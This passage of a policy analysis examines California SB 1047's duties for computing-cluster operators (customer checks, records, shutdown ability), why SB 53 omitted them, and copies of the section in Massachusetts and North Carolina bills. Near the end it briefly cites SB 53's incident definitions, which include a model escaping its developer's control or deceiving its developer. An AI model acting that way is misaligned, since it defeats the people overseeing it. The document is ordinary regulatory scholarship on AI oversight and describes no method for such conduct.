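Supporters made similar mistakes about section 22604, so apparently few people on either side read it closely. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which is sympathetic to the bill, also describes operators as assessing whether customers intend to "deploy" a model, and it assigns the duty to provide records to "the developer".

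The correction from "deploy" to "train" weakens the coalition's argument. Deployment comes after months of training and testing, so a customer reserving chips might not yet know whether it would release the model or which machines would run it. But the customer should be able to answer an operator's questions about training, because that is the job it is reserving the chips for.

### Personal and payment data

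CalChamber argued in the flyer that the operators' duties "violate customer privacy and security", but didn't explain how. The privacy and security claims need separate answers.

The privacy complaint is weak because Section 22604 would have applied only to customers using enough computing to train a model at a cost of more than $100 million, or perhaps to fine-tune one for more than $10 million. A student renting eight chips would not have had to disclose anything under this section. Nearly all customers above the threshold are companies, which have trade secrets but little personal privacy. The operator would also have needed most of the required details to send them an invoice.

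The customer's employees had the real privacy interest, because their names and home IP addresses could have ended up in the operator's files. Operators could have protected them by accepting corporate contact details, but the bill left that choice to the operators, so an engineer would have had no right under it to withhold a personal telephone number. The legislature could have fixed this by requiring operators to accept corporate details wherever those were enough.

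The security complaint is more serious, although the coalition never developed it. An operator's records would have shown which company was training a frontier model, on which cluster, and from which network addresses its administrators connected. A spy who wanted to steal the model's weights would find this information useful. The bill required developers to protect their models against sophisticated attackers, but section 22604 set no security standard for the operator's records. California's general data-security law protects individuals' personal information, which would not normally include a company's network addresses.

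Operators already keep such logs and have strong commercial reasons to guard them, because a cloud company that leaks its customers' secrets loses customers. But the bill would also have required operators to assess in writing what the customer planned to train, and to keep records of their checks for seven years, long after a password or network address had stopped being useful for running the cluster. The bill could have met most of this objection by adding one sentence requiring reasonable security.

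EFF worried more about government access to operators' records than about theft. It pointed out that the Frontier Model Division and the Attorney General could both request the records, and it asked how other law enforcement agencies might obtain them. The August amendments removed the division, so only the Attorney General would have had a right to request records under the bill. Other agencies would have needed a subpoena, a warrant or some other power of their own, as they do for any company's files. But EFF was right to worry, even after the amendments, because section 22604 would have made operators keep some of these records for years, leaving agencies with more to request.

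### Judging what a customer intends

The coalition's word "predict" overstates the duty, since the California Legislature attached no penalty to an honest assessment that turned out to be mistaken.

For technical reasons, cloud companies also have to learn something about a large customer's plans. A training run needs thousands of chips close together on a very fast network, because the chips exchange results many times a minute. A company that runs a finished chatbot can spread the work over several sites, since each chip or small group of chips can answer its own users. A customer who wants 50,000 chips in one place has therefore usually revealed a good deal about its plans before the cloud company asks. The size of the planned run is harder to establish, because a customer could honestly say that it was training a model without yet knowing whether the total would pass 10^26 operations.

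The objection about competition is stronger than the coalition's. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing and also develop AI models. Under section 22604, a startup that rented a cluster from one of them might have had to tell this competitor that its next model would be above the threshold, perhaps months before announcing it publicly. The bill didn't forbid the operator's sales staff from telling colleagues who were building the operator's own model.

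An operator can already infer most of this from the size of a large customer's order, which partly answers the objection. The bill also didn't require operators to ask about a model's design or training data, and customers could have insisted on a confidentiality clause, though a startup with little bargaining power might not have gotten one. The legislature could have limited the use of the information to compliance with the act, a common restriction on data that a law requires companies to collect. This would have cost operators almost nothing and given smaller developers less reason to fear being asked.

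### The "kill switch"

Critics used the term "kill switch" for at least three things: a device built into an AI model, a power for the state to turn models off, and a cloud company's ability to stop a customer's machines. Only the last was in section 22604.

The fear of a shutdown device inside the model came mainly from people who publish or use open models, whose weights anyone can download. According to CalChamber, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in *Fortune* in August that developers would hesitate to build on programs that someone might later delete. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had tried to address this fear in June, when its staff explained that a developer could put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of in the model itself, and would not have to shut down copies outside its control. The staff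 wrote that open models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

That assurance was correct for the developers' duty but incomplete for the operators'. Section 22604 would have required an operator to be able to shut down the machines running any model under a covered customer's control, including an open model the customer had downloaded. This would have affected few of the people Li had in mind. Computer science students who study open models don't normally rent enough computing to train a $100 million system, so the duty would not have applied to their use.

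EFF warned that unclear rules on who could demand the shutdown of a model might lead to "troublesome government control" over lawful uses. This concern was reasonable in March. The operators' section gave no official the power to order a shutdown, but the enforcement section let the Attorney General ask a court to order a model shut down or deleted in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

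The final text removed the express references to court-ordered shutdown and deletion, but it also removed the general condition that a court could act only after harm or under an imminent threat. Anthropic noticed this in August and told Newsom that the Attorney General could still seek injunctions to enforce the whole bill before any harm had occurred. A judge would still have had to find a violation of the act. For example, if a developer had released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, a judge could have ordered it to stop, and the operator's shutdown system would have helped carry out the order quickly, which would hardly have been an abuse. A lawful model used for a lawful purpose would have been at risk only if someone had broken the act in connection with it, so EFF's objection was much weaker by September than in March.

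The more practical danger is that an operator shuts down too much. Suppose a customer trains a new model on part of a cluster and uses the rest to run an older one that helps hospitals read scans. If the operator suspects the new model is dangerous and stops everything in the account, the hospitals lose their service. Only developers had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, even though operators would usually know less than developers about who depended on the customer's models.

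The best reply is that section 22604 required only the ability to stop the machines. Cloud companies already use that ability routinely to suspend accounts for unpaid bills or suspected hacking, so the hospitals face the same danger without the bill. But the reply would be more convincing if the bill had said how operators should use the ability. The legislature could have copied the sentence on critical infrastructure from the developers' section and required operators to be able to stop one job without stopping the rest. As written, an operator could have complied with a single switch for the whole account.

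### Duplication of federal rules

Anthropic's main argument for deleting section 22604 was that it "duplicates existing federal requirements", but Anthropic did not name those requirements. If it meant the Commerce Department's customer checks, it was mistaken to call them existing, because they were still only proposed in July 2024.

Some federal rules overlapped with section 22604. American companies may not do business with people and organizations under federal sanctions, so cloud companies commonly check their customers' names against the government's lists. Export controls also require companies to take care over who receives certain technology. An operator would therefore already have had some of the required information, mostly about identity and payment. But the requirements to obtain a customer's business purpose and assess its intent were new. A company that is not on any list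 can pass the federal checks without stating what it wants the computing for, and sanctions law doesn't require a cloud company to ask an ordinary American customer whether it plans to train a frontier model.

SB 1047 would have made any overlap with federal rules more burdensome than necessary. Section 22608 made the bill's duties "cumulative" with those under other laws, so an operator that met a federal rule would still have had to show that it met California's. The bill made an exception only where federal law overrode it. If the Commerce Department had finished its rule, operators would have had to run two sets of checks on their foreign customers and keep slightly different records for each. A clause accepting federal compliance as proof of state compliance would have solved the problem, and Anthropic could have asked for that instead of deletion.

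Later events further weaken the argument for deleting section 22604. The federal rule apparently never became final. If California had relied on it in 2024 and dropped the section, the checks on foreign customers would have depended on an unfinished proposal, and nobody would have had to ask American customers for any information.

Anthropic objected that the section was "outside the scope of developer safety". This was accurate, since section 22604 did not regulate how developers make their models safe. Anthropic wanted to reduce the bill to what it called the safety core, which would require large developers to publish safety plans and share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. It classed the customer checks among provisions without major benefits for reducing catastrophic risk. Whether the section's different scope was a flaw depends on what the bill was supposed to do.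 Publication and liability work well on a company like Anthropic, which has a reputation, an office in San Francisco and money to lose in court, but they work badly on the hidden developers that Wiener meant the customer checks to catch.

Even so, Anthropic had a point that the checks would have had limited benefit. An operator would not have had to refuse or report anyone. The checks would therefore have exposed a hidden developer only if the Attorney General asked for the right records at the right time, and perhaps only after a court had decided what those records included.

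### Would customers have moved elsewhere?

The coalition predicted a "significant risk that customers will move away from US-based cloud providers". It gave no figures and named no customer that had threatened to leave. In September CalChamber warned of a cost to the state in the "tens of millions of dollars" from the bill as a whole, mostly in lost future tax revenue, but attributed no part of that cost to the operators' duties.

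The checks would have been cheap compared with the contracts. Even if checking one customer cost $100,000 in staff and legal time, which seems a generous estimate, that is less than 0.1% of the cost of a $140 million training run. A customer would also have had trouble finding a replacement abroad. Few foreign providers had tens of thousands of leading AI chips on one network in 2024, and American export controls required a license to ship those chips to China and dozens of other countries. Moving to avoid the checks would have meant transferring large amounts of data, adapting the software and possibly waiting months for capacity.

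A customer trying to avoid a California statute would also have had little reason to leave the United States, because it could have looked for an operator in Texas or Virginia, probably beyond the reach of California's courts. California operators might therefore have lost some business to operators in other states, but that is a smaller and different problem from the one the coalition described.

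The customers with the most reason to move were those who could not safely answer the questions honestly. A shell company acting for a hostile government might well have accepted delay and a higher price to stay anonymous. The coalition's argument is therefore stronger as a criticism of the section's effectiveness than as a warning about the economy. If evasive customers can go to another state, one state's checks catch only the careless ones. Defenders could answer that few companies controlled the capacity, and that each large operator covered by the checks left evasive customers with fewer alternatives. But a national rule would clearly have worked better, and the coalition was right to prefer federal action on this subject, whatever its reasons.

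### Market prices that large customers do not pay

In August a separate group of trade associations and think tanks criticized the bill for using "average market prices" for cloud computing to decide whether a model had cost more than $100 million. Large customers negotiate their own prices, with discounts for long contracts, and these prices are rarely public, so an average would have been difficult to calculate.

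The criticism is sound. Suppose a customer needs 70 million H100-hours for a training run of 10^26 operations and has negotiated a price of $1.20 an hour, or $84 million in total. One market survey puts the average price at $1.30, which makes the cost $91 million for the purposes of the bill. Another puts it at $1.80, which makes the cost $126 million. The model is covered under the second survey but not the first, regardless of what the customer actually pays.

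The uncertain price was a defect in the bill, but only a nuisance for operators. For a developer, the price would have determined whether it needed a safety protocol, yearly audits and a statement to the Attorney General. An operator could have ignored the price and opened a file on every customer whose reservation reached the threshold number of computing operations. Some of those files would have been unnecessary, but each would have cost little, and nothing in the bill prohibited an operator from checking more customers than it had to.

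### The objection that the coalition dropped

Early in 2024 the coalition made the better point that nobody could tell who "operates" a cluster. It might be the company that owns the machines, the one that owns the software running them, or the one that controls a rented portion.

The legislature revised the section's wording in June, July and August but left "operates" undefined each time. The coalition omitted this problem from both the August flyer and the September veto request, where it still objected to the word "deploy", which had already been removed. Its March position was a better guide to what was still wrong with section 22604 than its final appeal to the governor.

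The legislature could have met the objection by placing the duties on the company that contracts with the final customer and controls its access. This would have covered resellers but not landlords. The coalition might have proposed something similar if it had wanted a workable law, but it wanted a veto, and a drafting error that the legislature could fix with one sentence was a weak argument for a veto.

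### The defenders' case

Supporters said little about operators. Wiener gave the Senate committee one sentence on them, about malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries. Economic Security California Action, one of the sponsors, wrote to the same committee about cloud companies' market power and their duty to publish uniform prices, which the legislature later removed from the bill. Encode Justice, another sponsor, listed testing, cybersecurity, limits on harmful uses and monitoring after release as the bill's key safeguards, all of which were duties on developers.

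Wiener's more general defense does apply to operators. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the vast majority of AI startups would have "zero new duties" because the bill applied only to the very largest models. Section 22604 used the same thresholds, so it would not have affected the vast majority of cloud customers. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the $100 million threshold as their first reason for calling the bill's requirements "not onerous", and that reason applies to operators too. Their other reasons concerned developers' risk assessments and shutdown duties.

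Independent commentators added little about cluster operators. thezvi, who read the entire bill, called it the best light-touch bill anyone was likely to get, but his short summary mentions operators only in parentheses, after the developers of very expensive models.

Defenders could have made a stronger case by pointing to the amendments between June and August, which had fully or partly resolved several of the critics' complaints. An operator would have kept records on a few very large customers, mostly using information it already had, and could have continued serving all of them. The penalty for a first failure would have been at most $50,000.

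That case shows that operators could bear the duties, but it is harder to show that the duties were useful. Mild duties are easy to evade as well as to comply with. Defenders who stressed how little section 22604 demanded would have had to explain how it could still stop a hostile state, and Wiener did not explain this in his single sentence.

### How much did the operators' duties matter in the wider fight?

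Objections to the duties of cluster operators mattered very little in the fight over SB 1047, which was mainly about whether developers should be liable for what other people did with their models, and whether that liability would discourage companies from releasing open models. CalChamber itself complained in its August news alert that the bill focused "almost exclusively on developer liability". In the same alert it cited Li, Representative Zoe Lofgren, and a group of academic researchers as critics of the bill. All three were concerned with open models and the science of AI risk, and CalChamber didn't report any comments from them about cloud companies.

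Critics also gave operators' duties little space. Anthropic spent one short bullet point on section 22604 in a seven-page letter in July. In August it mentioned the customer checks under "miscellaneous other issues", along with the deadline for reporting incidents and the protections for whistleblowers. EFF gave operators one paragraph in a three-page letter. CalChamber gave operators' duties the most prominence, ranking them second of its three main concerns in January 2025, behind developers' liability and ahead of vague definitions.

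CalChamber also used the strongest language. The August flyer called the customer checks "intrusive and unreasonable", and the September letter called them "extremely intrusive and industry-killing", though section 22604 had not become stricter for operators in between. Keeping a file on each of a few dozen customers seems unlikely to kill an industry. The coalition may have found the terms "know your customer" and "kill switch" useful because they sounded alarming to readers who didn't know how few customers would be affected.

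The negotiations are better evidence than the rhetoric of how strong the objections were. The Assembly privacy committee's list of topics on which Wiener had agreed to keep working after June included enforcement, whistleblowers, CalCompute and the new oversight board, but not the operators' duties. In August he gave up the Frontier Model Division and the pricing duty but kept section 22604. Anthropic still moved from not supporting the bill to believing that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. It told Newsom that the burdens of the customer checks and the other remaining provisions were "likely to be manageable" if the state enforced them with restraint.

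Deleting section 22604 would therefore probably not have saved the bill. The coalition would still have opposed the duties on developers, and Anthropic had already moved most of the way toward supporting the bill without the deletion. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost instead of the risks of how they were actually used. This criticism applied indirectly to operators' duties, which depended on the same thresholds, but he did not object to requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

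## Why does SB 53 place no duties on cluster operators?

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 regulates only the companies that train frontier models and places no duties on the companies that rent them the machines. Newsom, Wiener and the committees' staff gave no reason for this in the main documents from the bill's passage. The most likely explanation is that Wiener rebuilt the bill around an expert report about developers, and that nobody pressed him to restore the operators' duties.

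### Whom SB 53 regulates

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. SB 53 lacks SB 1047's $100 million cost condition, so a company that trains cheaply on new chips can be a frontier developer even if SB 1047 would not have covered its model. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

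SB 53 places most of its duties on large frontier developers. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a model, and must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't require developers to have outside audits or be able to shut a model down. Only large frontier developers face penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

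A cloud company doesn't train its customers' models, so it is not a frontier developer no matter how large its clusters are. Google, which rents out computing and also builds frontier models, has duties for its own models but none for a model that a customer trains on Google's machines. If a cloud company owns a small AI developer, the parent's revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold, but the duties fall on the developer.

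SB 53 could affect operators through their contracts. A large developer must describe how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and it may store those weights on rented machines. The developer might then need the operator to promise certain security measures. But the operator would owe that promise to the developer, and the state could not penalize the operator under SB 53 for breaking it.

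### CalCompute

SB 53 doesn't define a computing cluster. The only one it mentions is CalCompute, the public cluster for researchers and startups that SB 1047 had also proposed. A 14-member consortium would plan CalCompute and report by 1 January 2027 on its cost, funding and governance, and on how to choose its users. The University of California would preferably host it. The CalCompute provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them.

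The consortium would also survey California's public, private and nonprofit cloud infrastructure. This survey is the closest SB 53 comes to having the state examine commercial clusters, but the bill doesn't require any company to answer the consortium's questions or identify a customer.

CalCompute had strong support. At a hearing on 11 September 2025, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said that Stanford had about 300 of the specialized chips needed for large models, while Microsoft had 1.8 million. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said CalCompute was the one part of Wiener's work that everyone should agree on. SB 53 therefore kept CalCompute, which would widen access to computing, but dropped SB 1047's checks on who was using it.

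### Where did the duties drop out?

Newsom did not single out cluster operators when he vetoed SB 1047. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) mentions them once, where it describes the bill as covering developers and "those providing the computing power to train such models". He objected to the bill's size and cost thresholds and to its lack of an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. Other remarks in the message are consistent with placing duties on operators. He wanted "severe consequences for bad actors" and disagreed with the view that California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security.

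After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had criticized SB 1047. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) on 17 June after taking public comments on a March draft, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

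Wiener used the report as the basis for SB 53. In *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*, Bennett (2025) summarized the report's focus as transparency, incident reporting and which developers a law should cover, and also quoted it on whistleblowers and outside assessments. These recommendations all concern what developers should disclose and who should check it. The passages he quoted don't recommend that cloud companies check their customers.

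But some of the report's reasoning would have supported such checks. Chayes and colleagues concluded that a threshold based on training computing works best as an easy first filter for finding companies that may deserve closer scrutiny. Section 22604 would have used it in much this way, since operators would have questioned customers who made large reservations without any judgment that their models were dangerous.

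The report also favored thresholds that outsiders can verify. SB 53 adopts this idea by requiring California's Department of Technology, in its yearly review of the definitions, to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a definition applies. When a company trains on rented machines, the operator is the outsider best placed to verify the amount of computing, but SB 53 doesn't require the operator to record or report it.

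The table combines the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) with the summaries of each version in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

| Version in 2025 | Main contents or change |
|---|---|
| 7 January | A statement that the legislature intends to set safeguards for frontier models |
| 27 February | CalCompute and whistleblower protections |
| 27 March and 23 May | Adjustments to both |
| 8 July | Safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting for large developers |
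| 17 July | Yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 |
| 2 September | Audits removed |
| 5 September | The final scheme of frontier developers and large frontier developers, with reports going to the Office of Emergency Services |

None of these summaries mentions a duty on operators. The legislature's lawyers write them, and their summary of SB 1047, as LegiPlex reproduces it, described operators' duties separately from developers'. If any version of SB 53 had contained duties on operators, the lawyers would almost certainly have described them separately too.

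SB 53 never included the operators' duties. In February 2025 Wiener carried over CalCompute and the whistleblower protections from SB 1047 but left out all the safety duties, including those on developers. The July amendments are more informative because they restored a lighter form of the developers' duties but not the operators'. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes Wiener's announcement that he was expanding the bill to "boost transparency" and advance an industrial policy for AI. He also wanted to make AI development more widely accessible, which CalCompute would help to do.

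The whistleblower section of SB 53's July text came closest to covering operators. It would have stopped a large developer from using a contract to silence a company that supplied goods or services related to managing catastrophic risk. A company that only rented out chips probably would not have qualified for this protection, though one that also monitored a model for danger might have. The enacted law omits this clause and protects only the developer's employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents.

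### Which explanations have evidence?

The best-documented explanation is that Wiener deliberately wrote a narrower bill. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" in September and said it relied on transparency to ensure safety. Wiener described it to the committee as "very light touch". Private records about a cloud company's customers would not obviously fit in a law based on public disclosure by developers.

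However, these statements describe the whole bill, and none applies its reasoning to operators. The committee's staff knew about the earlier duties, because Bennett listed both the customer assessments and the operators' fines in his account of SB 1047. He noted that, unlike SB 1047, the new bill would not require developers to be able to shut down their models, but he made no similar comparison for operators. He also described large developers as companies with "access to" a very large amount of computing power. That description fits a cloud provider better than most startups, although the bill covered only companies that had trained a model or begun to train one.

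SB 53's focus on transparency didn't rule out duties for operators either. The bill requires some confidential reports to the state, such as the summaries on internal use, so a confidential notice from an operator about a very large training run would have fit. Wiener's choice to narrow the bill makes the omission understandable, but a narrow bill could still have included this duty.

Earlier industry opposition may have influenced Wiener. CalChamber still listed the operators' duties among its main complaints in January 2025, the month before he decided which parts of SB 1047 to carry over. He had good reason to avoid a fight over a minor part of a bill that had already failed once. This is an inference from the timing. By April, when SB 53 contained only CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) had received no timely letters of opposition.

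The later negotiations can't explain the omission, because none of SB 53's seven earlier versions had an operators' clause to remove. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Assembly committee in September that the final amendments came from talks with the governor's administration and other interested parties. The negotiators might have discouraged Wiener from adding a clause, but nobody at the hearing said so.

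The evidence that California was leaving the matter to the federal government is weaker. The Commerce Department's proposed customer checks were still pending when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but he didn't mention them. He cited the U.S. AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks, and wrote that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. Wiener had even less reason to wait for federal action. In his April 2025 statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee, he accused the new federal administration of "shredding the guardrails" on AI. In September he said he would prefer a single federal law but did not expect one soon.

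SB 53's drafters also knew how to avoid duplicating federal rules without dropping a duty. The bill lets a developer meet its incident-reporting requirement by complying with an equivalent federal rule that the Office of Emergency Services has approved for this purpose.

The last explanation is that no group pushed for the clause. This fits the record well, but the evidence is mostly a lack of recorded support. The working group supported developers' safety plans, and CalCompute had a sponsor, a committee chair and, according to Wiener, more than one campus that wanted to host it. The operators' duties had no comparable supporter in 2024, and none appeared at the hearing in September 2025.

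At that hearing, Assemblymember Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked whether people with bad intentions would "even care about following the law". She then raised the case of foreign actors whose revenue was too low for the bill's main duties and who were therefore "under the radar". Wiener replied that someone could always decide to go rogue, and that this was true of every law. In 2024 he had defended customer checks as a protection against malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries, so he could have answered more directly that SB 1047 tried to address this problem and SB 53 did not. Bauer-Kahan pointed Dixon to the whistleblower protections, but these help only when someone inside the developer knows about the danger and is willing to report it.

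The evidence suggests that SB 53 leaves out cluster operators more through neglect than by decision. Wiener started over from a report about developers, wanted a bill that Newsom would sign, and had no ally asking for the operators' clause. A private objection from a cloud company or the governor's office could also have contributed, but the public record contains no sign of one.

### One customer under the two laws

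Larkspur, the invented startup from the earlier example, illustrates the practical difference. Suppose it now plans from the start to use its whole 60-day reservation with Tidewater for one model, which takes just over 10^26 operations and costs $144 million. Larkspur is little known, has investors' money to spend and earns far less than $500 million a year. Suppose also that both laws apply to the two companies, which avoids the question of how far California's jurisdiction extends.

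| Stage | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Larkspur reserves the chips | Tidewater records its identity, purpose and intention to train; the Attorney General may request records | The state learns nothing |
| Before training | Larkspur publishes a redacted safety protocol and sends it to the Attorney General | The state learns nothing |
| A serious safety incident | Larkspur tells the Attorney General within 72 hours | Larkspur tells the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
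| Release | Larkspur must already have assessed whether the model could cause critical harm | Larkspur publishes a short report on its website |

If Larkspur obeys the law, the main difference is when the state hears from it, which depends on the developers' duties. Larkspur would have had to notify the Attorney General before the training run began under SB 1047, while under SB 53 the state may hear nothing until the model is released months later. Even then, a smaller developer's report only has to cover basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It can leave out how much computing went into the model, so a reader might not realize that the model was above the threshold. Larkspur doesn't have to publish a report at all if it keeps the model for its own use.

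The operators' duties matter if the developer, Larkspur, ignores the law. Under SB 1047, the cluster operator, Tidewater, would still have had a file on Larkspur from before training started. The Attorney General could have used that file to notice that Larkspur's safety protocol was missing, but only after asking Tidewater for its records and getting its customers' names.

SB 53 doesn't require Tidewater to keep a file. A Tidewater engineer could use the state's reporting system, which is open to the public, but only to report critical safety incidents, such as a model causing death by escaping its developer's control, or deceiving the developer in a way that greatly raises the risk of catastrophe. Training in secret doesn't count. SB 53 also wouldn't protect the engineer from retaliation, because its whistleblower section covers the developer's employees, not the operator's. The state would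 have to learn of the training from someone inside Larkspur or from a journalist.

If the state did find out, it could not impose SB 53's $1 million penalty, because Larkspur is not a large frontier developer. Wiener correctly said at the September hearing that smaller companies would have "a more limited obligation", but SB 53 itself sets no civil penalty for violating their disclosure duties. The Attorney General might instead seek a court order under California's unfair competition law.

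If Larkspur were secretly a subsidiary of a company with billions in revenue, it would be a large frontier developer and could face the penalty, because SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates. But the state would first have to discover the connection. The payment records that SB 1047 would have required Tidewater to keep might have helped it do so.

### Have later California bills restored the duties?

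The two 2026 measures closest to the subject, SB 813 and AB 1405, apparently place no duties on cluster operators either. Both grew out of proposals for outside checks on AI. In its original 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organizations to certify AI developers' safety practices. AB 1405, as the Senate Judiciary Committee described it in April 2025, would have created a public register of AI auditors and set standards for their transparency, confidentiality and conduct. Neither version required a cloud company to identify its customers. A later amendment could have added that duty, but it would have fit poorly in a bill about auditors or certifiers.

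An auditor also has a different task from the one section 22604 gave operators, because it examines a company that has agreed, or been ordered, to open its records. A developer that hides its training run from the state won't hire an auditor, but it still has to buy or rent chips.

SB 53's review process is unlikely to bring the duties back. From 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department could suggest covering more developers, but it isn't required to consider the companies that supply their computing.

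SB 53 may still let local governments regulate cluster operators. It overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. An operator that trains no frontier models isn't a frontier developer, so a county could argue that it can still require customer checks at a cluster within its borders. The operator would probably reply that such checks in effect regulate frontier developers.

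## Have other states proposed similar duties?

Bills in Massachusetts and North Carolina copied most of section 22604 in early 2025, but neither has become law. At the time, SB 1047 was the obvious text for legislators to borrow from if they wanted to regulate frontier models. After California enacted SB 53 that September, other states borrowed from SB 53 instead, which gave them rules for developers but none for cluster operators.

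General web searches for phrases from section 22604, such as "operates a computing cluster" and "sufficient to train a covered model", find no third copy. These searches can miss a bill that appears only in a state's legislative database, so there may be other copies, for example in Michigan or Rhode Island.

### Two copies of section 22604

Senator Barry Finegold filed S.37, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety*, in the Massachusetts Legislature on 17 January 2025, less than four months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill reproduced most of SB 1047, including the developers' duties, and added a fund for AI businesses.

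In his summary on the Massachusetts Legislature's website, Finegold calls the operators' duties "Know Your Customer provisions" and describes a "killswitch" for operators to use if a customer creates a damaging model. CalChamber's coalition had used "kill switch" to attack SB 1047, but Finegold apparently thought the term would make his bill more appealing. His summary is also more specific than the bill. S.37, like section 22604, required operators to be able to shut a customer down but didn't specify when they should.

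North Carolina's S735, *AI Innovation Trust Fund* (2025), followed on 25 March. It seems to be based on the Massachusetts bill rather than on SB 1047. Both bills set penalties for operators at half the California amounts, omit the word "integer" at the same point in one definition, and have the same doubled comma in the rule on keeping safety protocols.

| | California, section 22604 | Massachusetts, S.37 | North Carolina, S735 |
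|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Scott Wiener | Barry Finegold | DeAndrea Salvador, Michael Garrett, Natalie Murdock |
| Introduced | 7 February 2024 | 17 January 2025 | 25 March 2025 |
| Outcome | Governor vetoed it | Committee replaced it in October 2025 | No recorded action after 26 March 2025 |
| Cluster | Networking over 100 gigabits per second; at least 10^20 operations per second | Same | Same |
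| Customer | Uses enough computing to train a covered model (over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or large-scale fine-tuning) | Same | Uses enough computing to train a model that the Secretary of Commerce has designated |
| Identity, payment and purpose | Operator must obtain them | Same | Same |
| Intent to train a covered model | Operator must assess it | Same | Same |
| Connection records | IP addresses, with the date and time of each access | Same | Logs of "significant" access, following reasonable commercial practice |
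| Records for the Attorney General | Kept for seven years, provided on request | Same | Same |
| Shutdown | Resources training or operating any model the customer controls | Resources training or operating a covered model | Same as Massachusetts |
| Repeat customers | New checks before each use | Same | Same |
| Agency that could explain the duties in regulations | None | Secretary of technology services and security | Secretary of Commerce |
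| Maximum civil penalty for operators | $50,000, then $100,000; $10 million for related violations | $25,000, then $50,000; $5 million for related violations | Same as Massachusetts |

The most useful change is that both bills told a state official to write regulations for carrying out the whole act. In California, the Attorney General and the courts would have decided questions such as who "operates" a leased cluster. A Massachusetts regulation could have settled that question before anyone was sued, perhaps by assigning the duties to the company that controls the final customer's access.

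SB 1047 left room for dispute over whether its larger penalties for harmful violations could apply to an operator. Both bills also reserve those penalties for developers and halve them, to 5% of the cost of training for a first violation and 15% for a later one.

The narrower shutdown duty would have made less difference. It would have required operators to be able to stop only a customer's covered models, not everything the customer ran, but neither bill required operators to look at what their customers were running. An operator that could not tell a covered model from the customer's other work would still have had to shut off the whole account.

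The copies also kept most of the original's gaps. They don't require an operator to find out who owns a customer, or to refuse or report a suspicious one. They exempt developers' safety protocols, but not operators' files, from public records law. They use the same fixed speed threshold for a cluster, although the Massachusetts secretary would have made yearly updates to the amounts of computing that define a covered model. Neither bill defines "operates", although CalChamber's coalition had raised that problem in early 2024.

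### North Carolina's open-ended definition

North Carolina's S735 changed the definition of a covered model, which could have substantially altered the duties. The California and Massachusetts bills cover models above set amounts of computing and cost. S735 covers any model that the Secretary of Commerce identifies as "warranting proportionate regulatory oversight" because of its scale, field of use or potential impact. The Secretary could also sort covered models into tiers.

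This makes sense for developers, since a small model that decides who gets a job or a loan can do harm. It works badly for operators, whose duties depend on whether a customer uses enough computing to train a covered model. If the Secretary had designated a hiring model that one server could train in a day, almost every customer of a large cluster would have used enough computing to train it. An operator might have had to question thousands of customers, including the students and startups that the California thresholds spared, instead of a few dozen.

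The definition could also have had the opposite effect. If the Secretary had designated only particular existing models, a company training a new one would not have been training a covered model. The operator could truthfully have recorded that, and the company would have passed the check even though it was the customer most worth checking.

The Secretary could have avoided both results by setting a threshold in computing operations. The drafters may have expected this, because S735 requires the Secretary to update "the initial compute threshold" at least once a year. But the bill never sets an initial threshold for a covered model. The update requirement is probably left over from the Massachusetts text, which did set one.

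The rule on connection logs in North Carolina's S735 is better than California's, which might have covered every automatic connection. S735 required logs only of significant access and administrative actions, to the standard of ordinary commercial security. Those logs would usually include IP addresses, but S735 no longer required them, so an operator with poor logging habits could have left them out.

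There is little visible support for or opposition to the operators' clause in either state. The UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 735 (2025-2026)* (2025) describes the clause without comment. According to BillTrack50 (2025), S735 had six sponsors, all Democrats, in a Senate with a Republican majority, and its last recorded action was its referral to a budget committee the day after it was filed.

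Even if both bills had passed, they might have applied to few of the largest clusters. None of the seven very large sites counted earlier is in Massachusetts or North Carolina, so each state would have had the same difficulty as California in binding operators outside its borders.

### How Massachusetts lost the clause

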